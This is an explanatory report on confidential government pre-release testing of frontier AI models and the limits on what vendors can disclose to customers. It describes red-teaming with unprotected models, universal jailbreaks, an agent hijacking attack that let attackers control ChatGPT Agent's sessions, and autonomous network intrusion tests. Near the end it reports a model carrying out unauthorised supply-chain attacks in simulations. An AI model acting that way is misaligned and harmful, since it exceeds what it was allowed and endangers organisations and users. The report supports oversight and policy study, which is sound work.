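# Confidential Government Reviews of AI Models and What Vendors May Tell Their Business Customers

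## What is a government pre-release review, and who depends on its results?

A government pre-release review is a test of an artificial intelligence model, by or on behalf of a government body, before the model is generally available. The reviews cover frontier models, which are general-purpose systems among the most capable of their time. In the United States and Britain, the reviews are mostly voluntary. The developer, meaning the company that trained the model, lets government staff examine it, chiefly for dangers to national security such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Each resulting finding may be a measured capability, a weakness in the safeguards, a specific vulnerability or an overall judgement. A finding is neither a licence to sell the model nor a certificate of safety.

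Organisations that never meet the evaluators have a stake in what they find. An enterprise customer, or buyer, is an organisation such as a hospital or bank that buys a model, or a product built on one, for its own work. The vendor is whoever sells it the product, and may not have trained the underlying model. The evaluators have often seen more of that model than the buyer or the vendor will.

### What evaluators do with a model

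Much of the work is finding out what the model can do. The UK AI Safety Institute described four techniques in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The broadest and shallowest is an automated set of questions. In one early series, the institute looked at how successive models did on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Scores like these help experts decide what to investigate further. In red-teaming, specialists then try to get dangerous help from the model and break its safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much more a malicious person could do with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. Agent evaluations give the model a web browser, databases and a long task, and measure how far it gets with little human help.

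Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful work. They include training the model to refuse, scanning conversations for dangerous content with separate programs called classifiers, and banning accounts that misuse the model. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests.

Evaluators also want to test the model without its safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the refusal doesn't show whether it could, and someone may later find a jailbreak that gets past the refusal. Developers therefore keep "helpful-only" versions that have no safeguards. Anthropic used one for the system card of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its own and others' tests of a model at release.) Several of the chemical and biological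 scores in that card come from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals tended to lower the results. Government testers get similar access. Anthropic explained in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave American and British testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences.

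A customer could not repeat these tests, most obviously because it lacks the testers' access. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that, for the British institute's work on biological misuse, it supplied prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI noted that real attackers have none of these advantages. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Testers with this access can find flaws that outsiders would probably miss, but a flaw found this way may be very hard to exploit in the product on sale.

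The reviewers' skill also matters. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with the main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought the product's security measures made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which uses hostile text to redirect the model, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have remotely controlled the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but red-teamed the released version, so "pre-release" is a slightly inexact name for work that often continues after launch.

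Private companies may not hold some knowledge because it is classified, meaning that a government has formally restricted its disclosure on national security grounds. Much of what is known about nuclear weapons is classified. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, whose staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for dangerous nuclear conversations, at a classification level that allowed sharing, so even the developer worked from an edited version of what the government knew. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in a preliminary test on synthetic conversations and raised no false alarms.

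### The review bodies

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about its testing still call it CAISI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage it.

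The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is not a regulator. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In its 2024 account of its approach, the institute wrote that its tests are not comprehensive, that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", that it gives no warranty for the accuracy of its feedback, and that it is not responsible for a developer's decision to release. A buyer who hears only that UK AISI tested a model learns nothing about how the model did. The institute wrote in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its security work with developers is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Buyers may benefit from both, but the work is not a service to them.

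US security agencies took on a more formal role in June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer these models for government examination before giving them to "trusted partners", organisations that receive early access. The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks, help run the process. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, although the rest of the scheme is voluntary.

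### The voluntary testing agreements

CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with individual companies. NIST announced the first two, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British partner. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

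Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest public account of what those agreements cover. The agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment after it, and other research. Developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

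The older partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, changed at about the same time. A spokesperson told Axios that they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). All five major American frontier laboratories were then taking part, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It also reported that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing, so the arrangement depended on continued goodwill on both sides.

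### From the developer to the hospital

Suppose a rural hospital drafts discharge letters with a program sold by a software company. The company built the program on one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, which it rents through a cloud host. This arrangement is ordinary. The online reference jc-aiwiki lists Claude Fable 5 as available through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as directly from Anthropic. A community bank that uses a program to review loan files would be in the same position as the hospital.

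| Link in the chain | What it knows at first hand | What it can learn about a government review |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Their tests and findings, and any classified information behind them | All of it, within each agency's own access limits |
| Developer | The model's training, its safeguards, its own tests | Whatever feedback the evaluators give |
| Cloud host | How the service runs and which companies rent it | What the developer publishes or passes on |
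| Software vendor | The program's design, the instructions and data it gives the model, its own trials | The system card, public statements, anything the contract adds |
| Hospital | Its patients, its staff's habits, the errors in daily use | Public documents and the vendor's answers |

The hospital knows far more about discharge letters than the people who best understand the model's dangers, but far less about the dangers themselves. Its due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a product and its supplier before and during a contract, has to combine both kinds of knowledge, starting from documents the developer wrote. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card in-house, and outside evaluators tested some versions. The Norwegian research institute Simula found in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot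 independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for the preceding generation.

A cloud host is not necessarily better placed than the software company to learn a review's results. Google and Microsoft have their own testing agreements, but as developers rather than as hosts. NIST mentions "information-sharing" in its account of those agreements but describes no way for a host to learn how a rival's model performed.

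It also matters which version each party is talking about. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos relaxes some restrictions for vetted users. Yet Claude Security, which scans software for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan. If government evaluators had tested a helpful-only version, their findings would describe what the model can do, but would not show directly how either product behaves when customers use it.

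Some information also passes from customers to developers. Forrester reported in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that Anthropic retains customer data to detect misuse of those models and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The developer may therefore have records of a customer's use while the customer has no record of the government's tests.

Government decisions about a model sometimes abruptly affect customers further down the supply chain. When Simula's analysis appeared, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were out of service worldwide. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using them, citing immediate national security concerns, and Anthropic had complied by shutting them off for everyone. A hospital three links down the chain would have lost access even if the model was writing its letters well.

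### Five things that may be secret

Five things about a review can each be secret or public, independently of the others: the rules of the review, the fact that a particular model went through one, the test methods, the findings, and the changes the developer made in response.

Anyone can read the American executive order, but not the working framework under it. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised the framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would begin using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A buyer who learns that a model went through the process therefore cannot look up what the process requires.

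It can be just as hard to find out whether a given model has been reviewed. In May 2026, NIST reported a total of more than 40 evaluations but did not name the models. Anthropic says publicly that UK AISI, CAISI and the research organisation METR have all tested its models, but this statement is too general to show whether any particular model was reviewed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model covers internal and external jailbreak testing but does not mention a US government review. A reader cannot tell from that summary alone whether no review took place or OpenAI left it out.

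UK AISI withholds the details of its testing methods to prevent manipulation, since a developer that knew the questions in advance could train a model to pass them. Secrecy is decided test by test, however, and some methods are public. In October 2026, the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes DualChem as Scale's first benchmark through that partnership.

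When buyers ask about a review, they usually mean its findings. UK AISI publishes a selection of these, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security material. Digital Watch summarised one such publication in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models the institute had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, the Associated Press reported. Under the executive order, the agencies share their classified cyber assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a vendor that says it does not know the result may be telling the truth.

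Changes made in response to a review are often the easiest part to publish, since a developer can describe a repair without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw. NIST has referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own posts for the security improvements that followed its tests. Anthropic wrote that one universal jailbreak had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that attack. But these posts are still the developers' own accounts. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this. Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the institute could not verify that the final configuration worked.

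## How did US reviews become less public in 2026?

Most American reviews were already private at the start of 2026. CAISI had published reports on only a few of the more than 40 evaluations that NIST counted by May. In June the White House moved the testing of models' cyber capabilities into a classified process, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. In August the administration finished the rules for the new process and kept them secret too.

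### What CAISI published before June

CAISI's public model reports in the months before June 2026 were about Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It warned that the models' security weaknesses might endanger companies that build applications on them. It then evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On 1 May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

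These reports could help a company thinking of building on DeepSeek, but they told a hospital choosing between Claude and GPT much less, because American models appeared mainly as points of comparison. NIST does list a joint pre-deployment evaluation with the British institute, but it dates from when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. For newer American models, customers depended mostly on what the developers chose to publish, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts about the flaws CAISI had found.

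### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified way of testing models and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury shares the lead with the Department of War (formerly Defense), acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The Federal Register text does not mention CAISI.

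The agencies must first develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so it creates no classified tests of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, a risk that CAISI and UK AISI also study.

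Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

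Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although press accounts often describe the period as a window before public release. Anyone else may have to wait much longer to buy the model, and the developer may keep changing it and its safeguards in the meantime. A customer who hears that the government had a model for 30 days therefore can't assume that officials examined the version on sale.

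Nothing in Section 3 authorises agencies to impose "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. A developer can stay out of the framework without breaking any rule in the order, and joining does not give it a permit.

The order treats customers as users of AI but does not provide for showing them the test results. Section 2 gave Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools. Those tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate". Section 3 provides for sharing the classified assessments only with AI developers and researchers, so a rural hospital could receive a covered model to defend its network without receiving the government's assessment of that model.

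The order does provide for some security information to reach the public. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The patches could help the hospital fix its own systems, such as its database, but the hospital would not learn from them how easily someone could hijack the model that reads that database.

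### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's account of the story identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The White House and CAISI did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions.

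The government's reason for the instruction is less clear. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. That is the newspaper's account of officials' thinking; on the record, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Journal also described a dispute over who should do the testing. It called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Security concerns and a contest between agencies may both have contributed to the pause.

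According to the same account, the instruction stopped publication, but CAISI was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. After June, a developer could therefore truthfully say that CAISI had tested its model even though no public report existed.

The Journal described a pause during the order's implementation. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish where possible. The 1 August deadline passed without clearly ending the pause. Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, still described the centre as having "stopped publishing its research".

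### What still came out

The Associated Press's description is too broad, because CAISI kept publishing about Chinese models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Z.ai released it on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and covers much of what a buyer would want to know about an American model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and about as capable in cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping write software that exploits vulnerabilities, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models' safeguards did. But it seemed to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking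 better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however strong they are.

A second report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed on 23 July and covers two main tests of Moonshot's model. The first, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the worst outcome for a victim, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

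In the second test, The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached 28.5 steps on average. The two institutes warned that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberately planted attack path, so success in the test doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

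The report therefore includes findings about American models. Four closed models already on public release completed the simulated attack, and the most capable did so in six or seven of ten attempts. The text doesn't name the models, so a bank that uses one of the leading American models can't tell from it whether its supplier's model was among the four. Even if the bank knew, it would need to allow for the test conditions, because the institutes had switched off safeguards that are active in the public versions.

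The exception for Chinese models seems to have lasted. The two institutes updated the Kimi K3 report on 12 August, and NIST later posted an item about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. The centre also continued to publish general guidance, including practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. NIST has listed no report on an individual American model since the June instruction.

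Reviews of Chinese models may have stayed public because testing those models usually requires no agreement with the developer. The United States also has an interest in publicising weaknesses in its competitors' products, and Budd praised CAISI for steering businesses away from unsafe Chinese platforms. The halt in publication removed less information than the headlines suggested, because CAISI had previously published little about current American models. Customers mainly lost the prospect of future reports on them, at a time when the models were becoming much better at cyberattacks.

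NIST also started a separate project, the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported on 27 July that it would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. These grades could help a buyer compare products, but they would not replace a report on how well a model's safeguards withstand an expert attacker.

### The unpublished August framework

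A few days before the 1 August deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions that included the exact process for the new reviews, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration met the deadline without answering these questions in public and would not disclose who had seen the framework.

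On 4 August, representatives of more than ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, met Cairncross's office at the White House to go through the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the fullest account of the meeting. The White House confirmed that it would give the details only to the companies attending. A software vendor that builds on one of these companies' models but did not attend would therefore not receive the details, and neither would its customers.

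It is also unclear how final the framework was. White House officials had already called it complete, yet the people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together, with no single department or official in charge.

The framework covers only closed models, which customers can use but not download. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said that government advisers had told the companies they would not test open-weight models under the scheme for now. CAISI's summer reports largely fit this pattern, since they covered models that were open-weight or soon would be, though Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights when the report on it appeared. As a result, the US government has published more about the safeguards of some Chinese models than about those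 of the American models that most American businesses are likely to consider.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that companies could refuse to take part in practice, telling Yicai that a developer has no room to decline once the White House decides its model is a national security risk. The events of June support Ji's view, since the government had just restricted access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI by other means. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, suggested that the "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. A developer that wants to avoid such measures has a strong reason to cooperate with the reviews, whatever section 3 says about licences.

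The NSA's part in the scheme soon became more visible. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director said in late August that it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part. The agency has a practical reason to seek wide access, because it needs information about any model that might pass the threshold to tell which ones do. Wider access would also mean more models with a government assessment that customers can't read, and without a list of participants, customers can't work out which models those are.

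Some members of Congress objected to the secrecy. Just before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House in a letter what standards it used to evaluate models, and called for public rules set by law. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was also pending, 高 reported. In September the White House instead turned to another voluntary arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Audits could give customers a new source of information if the companies publish the results. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, the Associated Press reported.

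### A new name and a new reporting line

CAISI became CAISSI as part of a wider change in government vocabulary. An executive order in September promoted the term "super intelligence", as Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) noted. The federal government adopted it in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts considered it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). CAISSI's new draft guidance refers to "SI" where earlier documents had "AI". The new name does not make any finding more or less secret, but a buyer looking for past reviews now has to search under CAISSI, CAISI and the original name, US AI Safety Institute.

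The change in who supervises the centre could matter more. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, so organisation charts and published orders might not show the arrangement.

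The centre was in a weak position to resist outside direction. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House might politicise the centre's work, and that officials might change or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The AP story gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one if CAISSI keeps its findings on American models private.

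Trump created another body with a role in AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions but said Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science and technology advisers.

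## Why keep findings secret, and are the reasons good?

Officials in Washington have said little on the record about why findings on American models should stay secret. The UK AI Safety Institute has been more forthcoming. Its 2024 policy was to keep its methods confidential and publish only selected results. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

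There are five main arguments for secrecy. A report might help attackers. A newly found flaw needs time to be fixed. Tests lose their value once developers can read them. A result can reveal what intelligence agencies know. Finally, developers might stop cooperating if their secrets leaked. Each argument holds for some findings, but even together they don't justify keeping everything secret.

### What Britain published in December 2026

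A UK AI Security Institute publication of 1 December 2026 is a good test of these arguments. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, the older simulation used on Kimi K3, Zero Energy has no planted way in.

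*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the set-up. The company's corporate, management and research systems each had separate user accounts and permissions. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, and security software ran on the machines. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login. Its goal was to take control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password. The institute gave the models no further guidance.

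GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Headlines tended to cite GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warned that this run was not typical.

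UK AISI also published the weaknesses of its own test. It had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the machines lacked the latest security patches. No security team was watching for intruders. A router error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Unlike most businesses, the simulated company had no cloud services or real users.

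The results leave out much that a buyer would want to know. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its technical report, states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, or whether they could avoid detection on a monitored network. It also has not published results for other developers' models on Zero Energy, so a bank can't use the test to compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google.

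Even so, the publication shows that a government body can release a detailed finding about a named American model soon after testing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, and the British results followed two weeks later. Organisations that buy nothing from OpenAI could also use the results. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in frontier models changes their risk.

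This finding was fairly easy to publish, though. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own scale. One way to reach that level, according to OpenAI, is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. UK AISI's result therefore supported what OpenAI had already said publicly. The institute also chose which result to release. A report on how a model helps someone grow a pathogen, or on an unfixed flaw in its safeguards, would be much harder to publish safely.

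### Helping attackers

Criminals could learn from a detailed report which model to use, what it does well and which requests get past its safeguards. The Zero Energy results make this worry more serious because the models went beyond known techniques. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, using their knowledge of cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. A step-by-step record of a new attack could let a much less skilled person repeat it.

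An overall score carries far less risk. Someone who reads that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 still doesn't know how it did so. An attacker might use the score to choose a model, but developers publish similar information themselves. OpenAI reported that, on its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. An attacker could conclude that the older model is easier to misuse.

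Recent attacks also suggest that criminals don't depend on government test reports. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported the NCSC's view that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September but had exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers mostly combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. A published test score would probably have helped them little. The NCSC's evidence is less reassuring about new techniques, because these attackers were still succeeding with old ones.

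Withholding scores makes it harder for defenders to judge a threat. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evading detection. It concluded that the abilities Irregular had seen did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. UK AISI then reported success in all 11 completed runs against Zero Energy, a network it considered hardened. The two organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened", and Zero Energy had some defences switched off. Still, a bank that had read only Irregular's assessment might have underestimated the threat.

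The danger to the public justifies withholding attack steps, working jailbreaks and laboratory instructions, but it is a weak reason for withholding a score or a general judgement about a model. Details about biological and chemical weapons may have to stay secret permanently, because no software patch makes a dangerous recipe harmless.

### Time to fix a flaw

If an evaluator publishes a flaw before anyone has fixed it, every customer is exposed at once. Computer security researchers usually tell the maker privately and publish later. According to the security company MindFort, GPT-6 Astra found and combined two zero-days (vulnerabilities that the software's makers don't yet know about) during its pre-release testing. OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers. The public could learn that the flaws existed without learning how to exploit them.

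This argument supports secrecy only until the flaw is fixed, which can be quick. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in one business day. It also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, so it can check whether an old attack still works.

It is sometimes less clear when secrecy should end. A jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's. Someone also has to decide when a repair is good enough, and UK AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked. If evaluators had to wait for certainty, they might never publish. A fixed publication date, with extensions only for a stated reason, would avoid that problem and encourage the developer to make repairs quickly.

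Developers usually can't patch away a capability as they would a flaw. A short delay in disclosure may be justified while defenders prepare, but waiting for a "fix" to GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability would mean waiting indefinitely.

### Keeping tests useful

Developers could train a model on a published test deliberately, or by accident if the test's questions end up in the training data. The score then rises even if the model is no more capable than before, and governments lose a way to notice danger.

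GPT-6 Astra's results on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software, suggest how quickly a test can stop being useful. The model scored 100% on the standard version but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned the answers to the standard version, or the newer vulnerabilities may be harder. Either way, a test on which the best models all score 100% can no longer show which of them is more dangerous.

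Evaluators can write new questions instead of hiding the old ones, but good tests take a lot of work to build. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did. The institute has a good reason to protect the exact configuration, because it wants to run other companies' models on the same network. It could still publish a general description and the scores without giving developers much to train on. It also doesn't keep every test secret, as Ilott and Leung announced the release of dozens of evaluations on Inspect, the institute's free testing platform.

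The questions and exact set-ups can reasonably stay secret for as long as evaluators use them. Buyers can understand a score without seeing the questions, but they need to know roughly what the test measured and whether the safeguards were on.

### What intelligence agencies know

Some results would reveal classified information. If a government expert asked a model how part of a nuclear weapon works, reporting that the model answered correctly would confirm a secret to anyone who asks it the same question. A cyber test built on vulnerabilities known only to the NSA would raise a similar problem. Even the threshold for a covered frontier model might give clues about which attacks the NSA finds difficult, and so about its own capabilities.

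This is the best argument for lasting secrecy, and it can cover a whole finding as well as the details, but it applies only where the finding rests on classified knowledge. A hospital asking whether a malicious email could hijack its AI assistant does not need an intelligence secret. OpenAI has already published a result of that kind from CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent.

Cyber scores don't always reveal secrets. CAISI and UK AISI published Kimi K3's scores in July 2026, along with averages for leading American models. Zero Energy's results came out even though an arm of an intelligence agency had reviewed its design. The American executive order instead classifies the whole cyber benchmarking process, so outsiders can't tell which results would expose a secret. Budd (2026) noted that the NSA director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

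### Keeping developers willing to cooperate

Developers voluntarily give CAISI and UK AISI internal documents and models without safeguards, which competitors would like to see. If these leaked, or if every embarrassing result made the news, a developer might answer fewer questions or stop taking part. The government and the public would then know less about the model.

Events in Britain in autumn 2026 suggest that unfavourable publicity need not end a developer's cooperation with government testers. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other organisations then install. About six weeks later, the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. This is only one case, and outsiders can't see whether OpenAI became less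 frank. A developer with less to gain from British testing might react differently.

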